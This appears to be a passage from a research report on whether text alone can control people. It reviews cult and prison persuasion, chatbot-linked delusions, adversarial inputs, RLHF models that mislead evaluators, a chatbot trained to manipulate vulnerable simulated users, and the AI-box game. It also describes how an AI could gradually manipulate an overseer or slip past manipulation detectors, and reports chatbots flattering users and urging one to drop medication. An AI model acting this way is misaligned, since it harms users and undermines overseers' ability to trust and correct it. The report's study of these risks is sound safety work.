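| Still a full-time member after one year | 50 | 80% |

The church's success rate ranges from under 0.5% to 80%, depending on the starting point. Someone who interviews established members sees only the bottom of the table and may well conclude that hardly anyone escapes. The top two rows are more relevant to the claim that a sender could control a person chosen in advance, and even they overstate that control because these people had chosen to come. Barker also had no comparison group of similar would-be recruits who never attended a workshop, so some of the 4% might have joined without one.

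According to Iannaccone, Barker found no kidnapping, confinement or sleep deprivation, and people were free to leave. Conditions may have differed elsewhere. One visitor to the church's centre at Barrytown, New York, found that his backpack had disappeared when he tried to leave, and it reappeared only after he got angry and threatened to sue. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (1984), the anthropologist Galanti describes attending a three-day workshop in California under a false identity. She did not encounter the techniques she had expected, but the group's subtler influence on her was stronger than she had anticipated.

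The psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 potential converts through a 21-day series of workshops in the United States. He reported in *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980) that 71% left after the first two days and 9% eventually joined. About 20%, or 21 people, stayed past the first two days but did not join. By Galanter's measures, they accepted the church's beliefs as much as the joiners did and felt just as close to the group, but the joiners had weaker ties to people outside the group. Accepting the doctrine was evidently not enough to make someone join.

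An earlier study of the same church makes this point more strongly. In the mid-1960s, the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark observed its first American mission, which had about a dozen members in San Francisco. The mission's leader, Young Oon Kim, had tried lectures, press releases, radio spots and public meetings. According to Iannaccone, these won no converts. Every convert was a friend or relative of a member, or had first become close friends with one. Kim's group was tiny and had little money for publicity, so the failure of its publicity is weak evidence about how well better messages would work. But later research on many other religious groups also found that conversion depended on personal ties.

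Barker found that even among the first generation born to members and raised in the church, a large majority had left by 2011.

### The dispute over the concept

In 1983 the American Psychological Association (APA) asked the psychologist Margaret Singer to lead a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control. Its report described cults as using such methods to recruit and exploit people. In May 1987 an APA board declined to endorse the report, saying that it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. The board also said that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue, though critics of brainwashing theories often cite its decision as a rejection of the whole idea.

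Singer's best reason for distrusting outsiders' impressions, in *The process of brainwashing*, is that people who look at a group afterwards often can't see how it worked and wonder why any rational person got involved. Her explanation is that the group raises its demands gradually and hides where they lead, so a recruit never has to accept or refuse all of them at once. This plausibly explains how someone like Matthew could end up far from where he started. It doesn't show that he couldn't have refused, and the great majority of people who went to the same workshops did refuse.

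The critics have several good arguments:

- Richardson, in *A Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About New Religious Movements*, objects that supporters of the idea replaced physical force with affection and guilt, and then claimed that these worked even better than force. That is hard to reconcile with the number of people who walked away.
- The psychologist Dick Anthony argued that Schein and Lifton had mainly found reluctant compliance by people in captivity, so their work could not support a theory in which recruits lose their free will without any captivity. This is right about irresistible control. But Lifton himself wrote in 1989 that cults use patterns of thought reform "akin to" those he had studied, so he did see a connection.
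- Robbins, in *Constructing cultist mind control*, argues that "brainwashing" is a judgment disguised as a scientific finding, because people use the word only for influence they dislike.
- Barker points out that supporters relied heavily on former members, especially those whose parents had paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap them and hold them until they renounced the group. People who left by their own choice described the same groups much less harshly.

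In the late 1990s, the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki defended the concept of brainwashing by shifting it from explaining why people join a group to explaining why they stay. In his view, it happens to people who are already committed, and it makes leaving so emotionally painful that they feel unable to go. On this account, the 90% of workshop guests who never joined don't count against the concept, because nobody had yet tried to brainwash them. Zablocki also argued that researchers could test the idea and that his colleagues had stopped trying.

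Barker's figures cannot settle this argument. Half of those who joined left within a year, but only about a fifth of the remainder left during the next year. The church may have tightened its hold on the people who stayed, as Zablocki's theory would predict, but it is at least as likely that the least committed left first. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring the same members over time, including what they thought they would lose by leaving.

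Money affected both sides. Singer was a paid expert witness in lawsuits against religious groups, while the Unification Church and other movements paid for conferences that some of their academic defenders attended. Barker, whose research was funded by public and charitable bodies, defended attending them.

By the late 1980s most sociologists of religion had sided with the critics, and two scholarly societies had agreed to support a court brief against the theory. In 1990 a federal court in California excluded Singer's testimony on thought reform from a criminal trial. Psychiatrists have kept a narrower version of the theory. The DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders published in 2013, gave "prolonged and intense coercive persuasion" as a possible cause of lasting changes in a person's sense of identity, with examples including captivity, torture and recruitment by cults. In *The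 Instability of Truth* (2025), the historian Rebecca Lemov argued that accounts of the Korean War prisoners had overlooked how much trauma they suffered before anyone tried to persuade them. If so, the lectures and confessions explain even less of what happened to them than people supposed.

### Governments that tried to control individuals

The CIA took the Korean confessions seriously enough to look for a technique of its own. In 1953 it began MKUltra, a secret programme run by the chemist Sidney Gottlieb, which paid for research on LSD and other drugs, hypnosis, sensory deprivation and electric shock. Some subjects did not know they were part of an experiment. One was Frank Olson, an Army scientist, who fell to his death from a hotel window nine days after Gottlieb's team slipped LSD into his drink.

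The project most relevant to verbal persuasion took place in Montreal, where the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron tried to erase his patients' habits of mind and install better ones. He used heavy electric shocks and weeks of drugged sleep, then played them short recorded messages for many hours a day. The CIA supported the work for several years from 1957. Many patients lost memories, some spanning years of their lives, but there is no good evidence that the recordings gave anyone a new personality. Cameron had far more control over his listeners than any writer has over a reader, and he could repeat a message as often as he liked. However, the shocks and drugs may have made the messages less effective, because a sedated person is less able to take in an argument.

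In 1972 Gottlieb concluded that the programme's materials and techniques affected individuals too unpredictably to be useful in secret operations. The next year the CIA destroyed most of the files, so the public record is incomplete. But Gottlieb was writing for colleagues and had good reason to report any success.

The American military later reused the methods Biderman had described. In 2002, trainers at Guantánamo Bay taught interrogators from a chart copied almost exactly from his article, although he had written it to explain how captors obtain false confessions.

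### What a text could supply

The strongest methods here all depended on things that a text can't provide by itself. The Chinese prisons used hunger, manacles and months in a crowded cell, and still produced few lasting converts. The Unification Church used friendship and kept about one workshop guest in 25 for two years. None of these methods is reliable by the report's definition. The people who ran these programmes had strong incentives and years to learn from their failures, so their low success rates are more informative than those of a single experiment. A much larger search might still find methods that work better.

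An AI system that talks to someone every day could reproduce some of the conditions of coercive persuasion. It could give them patient attention for months and raise its demands as gradually as Singer describes. Several AI systems that seemed independent could also agree with one another, imitating the unanimous cellmates Schein considered so important. Text can't physically confine anyone, but some people already live or work mostly alone, and they may come to rely on one system for both company and information.

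Galanter's result suggests that relationships with other people protect an overseer better than firm opinions do, because the people who dropped out after the first weekend believed as much as those who joined. The prisoners in Korea made some of their worst decisions when they had nobody they trusted to ask. A reviewer who discusses doubtful cases face to face with colleagues is better protected than one who works alone with the system, as long as the colleagues don't all get their information from the system too.

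## Delusions reported after long chatbot conversations

Since 2025, journalists and psychiatrists have described people who came to hold extreme false beliefs while talking with a chatbot. Nobody had set out to give them these beliefs, whereas cult recruiters and prison interrogators meant to change people's minds. The press calls this "AI psychosis", which is not an official diagnosis. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that does not change despite conflicting evidence. Most reported cases involve delusions, usually grandiose ones, without the hallucinations or disordered thought that often accompany psychosis, according to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a review of the clinical question.

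### Three cases

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over 21 days he spent about 300 hours in the conversation and came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He wrote to government security agencies to warn them. He had no history of mental illness. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the ideas were real, and it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing them when he described them to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were true near zero. The New York Times later read the whole transcript of his conversation with ChatGPT. Brooks sued OpenAI that November.

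Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in New York, used ChatGPT for spreadsheets before asking it about the theory that the world is a simulation. The chatbot told him he was a special soul sent to wake others, and advised him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medicine, take more ketamine and see less of other people. He talked with it for up to 16 hours a day, and the most dangerous phase lasted about a week. He and his mother told The New York Times that he had no history of illness that could explain a break with reality, though he was recovering from a breakup and took drugs that can affect perception. He later came to doubt the chatbot's story but still believed it was conscious.

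Doctors at the University of California, San Francisco published a third case. PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion* describes the patient as a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how the technology worked. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, took antidepressants and stimulants, and had never been psychotic. After losing a lot of sleep, she became convinced during long chatbot sessions that she could use the chatbot to communicate with her dead brother. The delusion cleared in hospital with antipsychotic medication. It came back three months later, after she had stopped that medication, restarted the stimulants and kept using chatbots heavily.

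Brooks's belief may not have been a delusion in the clinical sense, since one contrary answer from a new source ended it. He seems more like someone who was misled for a very long time by a system with no plan to deceive him. The woman in San Francisco was clearly ill, but sleep loss and stimulants can each contribute to psychosis without a chatbot.

### How common the cases are

The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected almost 300 accounts like these, but nobody knows the size of the population they come from. OpenAI, Anthropic and two groups of hospital researchers have published figures as shares of a known total.

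OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, using definitions that clinicians reviewed. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They had one Claude model screen out irrelevant conversations and another grade the rest. A conversation counted as severe if, for example, the chatbot confirmed a delusional belief or supplied invented information. They also looked for signs that the user had adopted the false belief, such as acting on it.

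The hospital studies searched patients' records for words such as "chatbot". According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025, then read every note that matched. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) used the same method at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for December 2022 to April 2026. The Vanderbilt study included only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and two raters judged whether chatbot use had made the psychosis worse.

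| Who counted | Out of | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users active in a given week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Messages | The same | 0.01% |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million conversations | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076%, about 1,140 |
| Sharma and colleagues | The same conversations | Signs that the user had adopted the distortion | 0.048%, about 720 |
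| Danish researchers | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | Notes compatible with harm from a chatbot | 38 patients, 11 of them with delusions |
| Bergson and colleagues | 215,712 patients in mental health care | Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 patients, 0.013% |

Bergson and colleagues say their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's figures, but the resemblance is probably a coincidence. Their figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of one week's users and of messages.

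Journalists quote OpenAI's share most often. *An Echo Chamber of One* converts it into about 560,000 people, assuming 800 million weekly users. OpenAI warns that searching for something this rare will produce false positives. If its system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 560,000. The figure could also undercount people with delusions, because it covers only psychosis and mania, and OpenAI's definitions treat isolated delusions as a less severe sign, so Brooks might not have been counted.

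The Anthropic figures have similar problems. The grades were within one severity level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so some conversations graded "severe" may be moderate. Some of the adopted beliefs were about a romantic interest's hidden feelings, which is far from psychosis. But the researchers consider the 0.048% a lower bound, because many people who act on a false belief never return to the conversation to mention it. Most users who adopted a distortion kept believing it.

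The hospital figures miss every patient whose clinician did not ask about chatbots or did not write down the answer. They also describe people already in psychiatric care, so neither study can give a rate for the public.

### How agreement builds on itself

Most explanations describe a feedback loop. The user brings up a theme, such as a theory of physics or a lost relative, and the chatbot agrees and adds detail. The user treats the reply as confirmation and goes further, and the chatbot agrees again. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree "sycophancy".

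In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) looked for this loop in 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. They used a language model to label each message, and on a sample its labels matched those of the majority of human raters about 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% gave the user or their ideas grand significance. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot implied that it was conscious. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within its next few messages.

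These logs came from a support group, press contacts and volunteers, and the researchers left out any that showed no delusions. They had no logs from heavy users who came to no harm, so they can't show that those users received less flattery. The much larger Claude sample does provide evidence for the loop. Among conversations that could seriously or moderately distort someone's view of reality, the most common mechanism was agreement with what the user already believed, and outright invention was rare. Most of these users built on the chatbot's replies, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on.

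*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) argues from a mathematical model that even a person who weighs evidence perfectly could spiral into delusion. A simpler calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose someone gives a wild idea a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true and assumes that the chatbot agrees with 60% of true ideas and 40% of false ones. Each agreement then multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5. After 17 agreements the idea seems about as likely to be true as false, and after 30 the odds are about 190 to 1 in its favour. But if the chatbot agrees with everything, its agreement is not evidence and the odds should not have changed. The user's mistake is to misjudge how readily the chatbot agrees and to count thirty replies from one system as thirty separate pieces of evidence.

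In the published model, restricting the chatbot to true statements reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, because the chatbot can still choose which truths to mention.

Although nobody intended these results, training may have encouraged them. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval from users than average. Training on users' ratings therefore weakly favours replies that please people, and some people are pleased by replies that mislead them. Newer models may still have this problem. When researchers had current chatbots write the next reply in conversations from 18 affected users for *DelusionEval* (2026), the chatbots still showed behaviours linked to delusional spirals.

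### Which came first

Someone who is becoming psychotic may sleep less, withdraw from friends and feel an urgent need to explain a discovery. A chatbot is available all night and keeps replying, so the illness could cause the heavy use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who thought that coded messages online were guiding him on a mission. Doctors had already diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication by the time he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot, so it can't have started the illness, though it may have made him harder to treat.

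Something other than the chatbot can cause both the illness and the long conversations. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania followed drug use, and whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She sent it thousands of messages, starting three months before she reached hospital, which is consistent with the chatbot contributing to her illness. But she also had a fever, total insomnia and fluctuating confusion, which point to a possible physical illness.

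Many cases will also be coincidental. According to Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and psychosis most often begins at about that age. A 2019 review of international studies led by Hannah Jongsma put the rate of new psychotic disorders at roughly 27 per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users fell ill at that rate, about 216,000 would develop psychosis in a year, or more than 4,000 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. Roughly 0.3% of people have schizophrenia at any time, which would be about 2.4 million users. OpenAI's figure of 560,000 is well within what one would expect if chatbots caused no harm.

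The Vanderbilt study gives some idea of how often a chatbot might start an illness in a healthy person. Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among patients who had used chatbots harmlessly. But 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before. The raters judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 cases, had become the subject of the delusion in 6, and had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3. They worked from clinical notes, and their rating system has not been clinically validated. Bergson and colleagues also note that 24 of the cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. That is weak evidence against the model, because ChatGPT's audience also grew enormously in those years and clinicians had more reason to ask about it.

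Even if chatbots cause some illness, they may do so through lost sleep rather than through their words. Someone who talks to a chatbot for 16 hours a day isn't sleeping much, and sleep loss can trigger mania in vulnerable people. A video game that kept them awake might do the same.

### What could settle it

Researchers can't ethically give vulnerable people a flattering chatbot to test whether it harms them. But a company that plans to release a less agreeable model could give it to a random half of its users some months early and, with their consent, compare the two groups' psychiatric diagnoses. Because the groups would be chosen at random, reverse causation could not explain a difference between them. If the more agreeable model doubled the rate of new psychosis from 27 to 54 per 100,000 a year, the study would need to follow about 87,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80%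 chance of detecting the increase. If it raised the rate by only a fifth, each group would need about 1.6 million people. A hospital couldn't recruit that many, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could. The main difficulty would be getting reliable diagnoses, though countries with national health registers could supply them.

UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that would compare patients' dated chat logs with their medical records. The study could show whether patients' delusions or their heavy chatbot use came first, though psychosis often develops so gradually that its start is hard to date. To estimate how much chatbots raise the risk, researchers would also need the logs of similar people who stayed well.

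### Whether a sender could use this

These cases are the best evidence that a text-only exchange can play a part in an extreme change of belief, in some cases within weeks. They don't show that text can reliably control people, because the change followed the person's own interests. Torres brought up the simulation theory, and the woman in San Francisco was grieving for her brother. In the calculation above, the chatbot would have strengthened the opposite idea just as readily if the user had proposed it. No study shows that a sender could choose the belief or the victim.

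The low rates are also some reassurance about any particular person, but they come from chatbots that weren't set up to cause delusions. In Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, models could shift people's beliefs in a direction the researchers chose, though only in a single sitting and on theories the participants were already unsure about. Nobody has tested a system designed to change someone's beliefs over hundreds of hours of conversation.

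The users also did not fully control the theme. Torres chose the subject, but the chatbot advised him to give up his medication. Sharma and colleagues found users who had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, acting on beliefs that Claude had confirmed. A hostile system could wait for someone to develop an obsession and then try to influence what they did about it. But Brooks, like Troy Hunt, was still pursuing his own aims when he wrote to the security agencies.

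An overseer working full-time might spend 300 hours with one system in about two months. Brooks was right to look for a second opinion, but for weeks he sought it from the system that had misled him. When The New York Times gave Gemini and Claude his conversation to continue, both went along with the fantasy much as ChatGPT had. Gemini was useful to Brooks when he gave it the claim without the conversation.

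## Experiments that search for inputs that mislead people

In the experiments that come closest to the worst case, researchers use a computer to search for inputs that should push people toward an error, or toward a choice picked beforehand, and then test those inputs on real people. Nobody ran such a search to find the words that misled Allan Brooks. Each result is a lower bound on how strongly people can be influenced, because a better search might have found a stronger input. Most of these experiments use pictures or simple games, so what they show about text depends on why the inputs worked.

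### Pictures that people misread

A program that labels pictures gives each possible label a probability. Anyone with a copy of the program can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would alter those probabilities. To make an adversarial example, an attacker repeatedly calculates these effects and changes each pixel slightly in the direction that favours a wrong label. The attacker is looking for the change δ to a picture x that makes P(wrong label | x + δ) as large as possible while no pixel changes by more than a limit ε. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, and a change of 2 is usually too small to notice.

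Nobody can run this calculation on a brain, but pictures that fool one program often fool others that the attacker has never seen. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such pictures also fool people. They made pictures designed to fool ten programs at once, after adding a step to the programs that blurs a picture roughly as the eye does. Each of 38 people then saw pictures for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

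People made more mistakes with the altered pictures than with pictures that had the same pixel changes applied upside down, so the mistakes were not due only to reduced image quality. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered toward "dog", and they chose the label the changes favoured more than half the time. People with no time limit generally labelled the pictures correctly.

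In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested people without a time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same picture, for example an omelette, with one version altered toward "cat" and the other toward "truck", and picked the one that looked more like a cat. When no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels, people picked the version altered toward the category they were asked about 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A neural network that had not been used to design the pictures picked it 85.3% of the time. If the alterations determined some choices and the rest were guesses, they determined about 4% of people's choices and about 70% of the network's.

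Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who worked on both experiments, saw the result as a reason to worry about targeted manipulation in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*. He thought he "wouldn't stand a chance" against video, audio and text generated for his own brain. A 2-point bias on a question with no right answer is weak evidence for that, although it shows that people and machines share some sensitivities nobody had noticed.

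Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people agreed with machines' labels for earlier adversarial pictures mostly by making educated guesses from features such as colour. Agreement fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for details such as which answers were offered. The later experiment partly answers this objection, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on which label they were asked about.

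Pictures designed with a better model of human vision had much larger effects. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) designed pictures with "robustified" networks, which are trained on adversarial examples to make them harder to fool. Earlier work had found that such networks resemble the primate visual system more closely than ordinary networks do. The researchers recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for a fifth of a second, and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal.

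| Experiment | Largest change allowed | Viewing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 32 brightness levels for any pixel | 63–71 milliseconds, then noise | More errors than with the same changes turned upside down |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | 2–16 levels for any pixel | Unlimited | 52% picked the favoured version at 2 levels (chance 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | About 20 levels on average over the picture | 200 milliseconds | About 90% no longer named the original animal; 60% named the animal the researchers had chosen (chance 11%) |

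The figure of 20 levels comes from converting the researchers' limit, a total distance of 30 on a scale where two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds had little effect on how often people stopped seeing the original animal.

The third experiment worked so much better because of the model that guided the search, not the size of the alterations, since the first experiment allowed larger ones. Within the same size limit, alterations designed with an ordinary network and blends with a real photograph of the target animal both had almost no effect on people. The robustified networks needed no data from the people who later saw the pictures, so a good enough model of the viewer can replace the viewer in the search. One computer chip could produce a hundred pictures in under five minutes.

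It is less clear that Gaziv and colleagues misled anyone. If their alterations draw a dog's muzzle into a bird's feathers, someone who answers "dog" may be describing the picture accurately. Similarly, deleting "not" from a sentence can reverse what a reader believes without exploiting any weakness in the reader. The biases that people show with unlimited time are better evidence of error, but they are tiny.

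Flashing light affects some people much more strongly than any of these pictures does. In December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* with rapid red and blue flashes sent nearly 700 viewers in Japan to hospital, most of them children. In 2016, someone who knew that the American journalist Kurt Eichenwald had epilepsy sent him a flashing animation on Twitter, and he had a seizure. This was a sensory hijack of a chosen person by a single input, but it depended on a rare condition that the sender knew about, and a seizure incapacitates the victim rather than making them do what the sender wants.

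Text has no known equivalent. People with a rare condition called reading epilepsy can have seizures when they read, but the trigger is the activity of reading, and nobody has found a sentence that causes seizures in ordinary readers.

### Steering choices in simple games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, applied a similar search to decisions. In their first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and saw a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The researchers wanted players to favour one square, which they had picked in advance. They worked in three steps:

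1. They trained a neural network on records of 484 people who had played the game normally, until it could predict a player's next choice from that player's earlier choices and rewards.
2. They trained a second network to steer the first. It decided which square would pay on each turn, and it earned points whenever the simulated player chose the target square.
3. They let the second network decide the rewards for 157 new people. The first network followed each person's choices as they played, and the second used its running estimate to set the next reward.

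The steering network had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not favor the target by giving it more. People still chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. The network assigned the target's rewards to turns when the player was likely to choose it, and the other square's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to choose that one.

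Success at steering depended heavily on the model of the player used in training. A steering network trained against a model of human players got simulated humans to choose the target 76.4% of the time. A network trained against a standard learning algorithm reached only 58.1% on the same test. Its gain over 50% was about 70% smaller.

The researchers also tried two other games. In one, people had to press a key for a common shape and hold back for a rare one, and the network chose when the rare shape would appear. The average number of errors over 350 turns rose from 9.5 to 11.7. In the other, a person invested money with the network, which decided how much to return. A network trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first and then cut its repayments, while one trained to produce a fair outcome narrowed the gap between the two players' earnings.

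These results fall far short of hijacking. People have no prior preference about which square to press, and the players responded sensibly to a misleading record of which square paid, much as phishing victims respond sensibly to a false premise. The researchers also controlled everything the players learned about the game.

Dezfouli and colleagues point out another limit, which would matter more for text. Their predictive network was trained on people playing under normal conditions, but a steering network tends to push people into situations outside that training data, where the predictions may be poor. An input that could replace someone's goals would be very far from normal conditions.

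Later experiments have come a little closer to an overseer's work. Researchers modelled how people combine an AI system's recommendation with its explanation, then used the model to alter the explanations. The changes shifted people toward the decisions the researchers had targeted, and people often noticed nothing wrong with the explanations.

### Training models to win approval

Most chatbots go through a similar search before release, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a second model to predict people's ratings of answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that this model rates highly.

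In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF, which trains models on human feedback, also makes wrong answers more convincing. They used two models that were small even for 2024. One answered multiple-choice questions about a long passage and argued for its answer, and the other wrote short programs. They hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. They paid more for correct verdicts.

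After training, evaluators approved of 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, but the work was barely more accurate. To see what had changed, the researchers looked at cases where the model was wrong both before and after training:

| Task | Time limit | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on ratings for this task | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
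| Questions, trained on general chatbot ratings | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models supported their wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations, and their arguments contradicted themselves less often. Their faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. On the programming task, evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained model's work. They spent slightly longer on it, 558 seconds against 540, and ran slightly more tests.

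The time limit probably accounts for much of the effect on the questions. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (some 3,700 words), which would take an ordinary reader about 15 minutes. Someone with three minutes has to rely on the model's argument, so the experiment is better evidence about hurried reviewers than about careful ones.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* casts more serious doubt on the result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially likely to reward bad answers. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. The evaluators did approve of more wrong answers, so the data are still evidence about how people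 judge answers, but they no longer show that normal training produces a model like this one.

Carroll had also worked on an experiment, published in 2024 by Marcus Williams and others, that deliberately used gullible raters. It trained a small chatbot to win approval from users simulated by other language models. Some of these users rewarded the chatbot for manipulating or deceiving them, and it learned to do so. In one conversation, it told a simulated user recovering from addiction to take methamphetamine to get through the week. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to recognize them and treated everyone else normally.

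No real people took part, so the experiment cannot show how easily people are manipulated. It does show that ordinary training methods can produce manipulative behaviour when some users reward it, and that a spot check of typical conversations could miss it. The researchers tried to prevent this with extra safety training and by having another model filter out bad conversations, which helped in some cases but made the manipulation subtler in others. The chatbot also learned which users to target, as Working America did with voters, but this took a training run rather than a series of field experiments.

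### Talking someone into opening the box

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, was arguing with people who thought a dangerous AI would be harmless if it could only exchange text with a human guard. He offered to play the AI against anyone who believed no AI could talk them into releasing it. The game became known as the AI-box experiment.

The two players typed messages to each other for at least two hours. The guard, called the gatekeeper, had to keep paying attention but could use any argument, drop out of character or simply keep refusing. The AI player could not offer real money or make real threats, and won only if the gatekeeper deliberately let the AI out. Both agreed never to reveal what they had said.

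Yudkowsky won the first two games, with $10 and $20 at stake. He later played three more for much larger sums, won one, lost two, and stopped. Three wins in five games is consistent with a true success rate between about 15% and 95%. Among later players, Justin Corwin reported winning most of about two dozen games. In 2013, a player who calls himself Tuxedage reported one loss and, months later, two wins.

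The games fit the control claim better than most formal experiments because one person used only text to try to change a particular person's decision, and the gatekeeper had said beforehand that it wouldn't happen. But they are very weak evidence. The gatekeepers were volunteers who found the idea interesting, and players who lost may have been less likely to report it. Letting a fictional AI out of an imaginary box does no harm, so it need not conflict with anything the gatekeeper cares about. Some gatekeepers may have decided that a win for the AI would help persuade others to take the risk seriously. Nobody has published the transcripts of Yudkowsky's games, so readers can't check why those gatekeepers gave in.

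Even if every report is accurate, the losses matter as much as the wins, because they show that a determined person with two hours and a willing opponent did not always succeed.

### How well a machine can predict one reader

The picture and game experiments worked because researchers had a model that responded much as people do. A search for text that controls people would need a similar model of readers. In the large British study of chatbot persuasion, using a model to choose among drafts made the chatbot only a few points more persuasive. In 2026, two groups of researchers tested how accurately language models can predict changes in people's beliefs.

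In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example on whether to start investing. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful, such as selling something, or benign. Participants rated a related belief before and after the conversation. Language models that read the conversations predicted the change in belief with a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, which accounts for about a tenth to a quarter of the variation between people. Some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little.

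Shen and colleagues also tried four existing methods for detecting manipulative language, but the methods' scores did not track how far people's beliefs moved. Screening an AI system's messages for manipulative wording may therefore block ineffective messages and let effective ones through.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), people argued with GPT-5 about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" and rated their agreement after every message. About half barely changed their ratings. The others shifted a long way early on, then went part of the way back. The method sorts people into groups, so it would produce groups even if susceptibility varied smoothly from person to person.

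Many researchers test persuasive systems on a language model that plays the part of a person. Moore, Goodman and colleagues found that these stand-ins did not change their beliefs as people do and were too easily moved by a crude persuader. A search against such a stand-in would find messages that work on it, but not necessarily on people. The researchers built a better stand-in that keeps an explicit record of a few connected beliefs and updates them after each message. Another language model rated how human the responses looked on a 100-point scale, giving the new stand-in 81, real people 80 and ordinary stand-ins about 65. Because the judge was a language model, these scores are weak evidence of whether the stand-in could predict what a particular person would do.

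An inaccurate model limits how much a persuader can gain by searching through many messages. Suppose that the effects of possible messages on one reader follow a bell curve, and that a model's predictions have a correlation of r with the true effects. If a persuader picks the message with the highest prediction out of N, that message's expected advantage over an average one is r × m(N) standard deviations, where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. For a million messages, m(N) is about 4.9, so the expected gain with a perfect model is about 4.9 standard deviations. With r = 0.4, the expected gain is only about 1.9, which a perfect model would achieve with about 24 messages.

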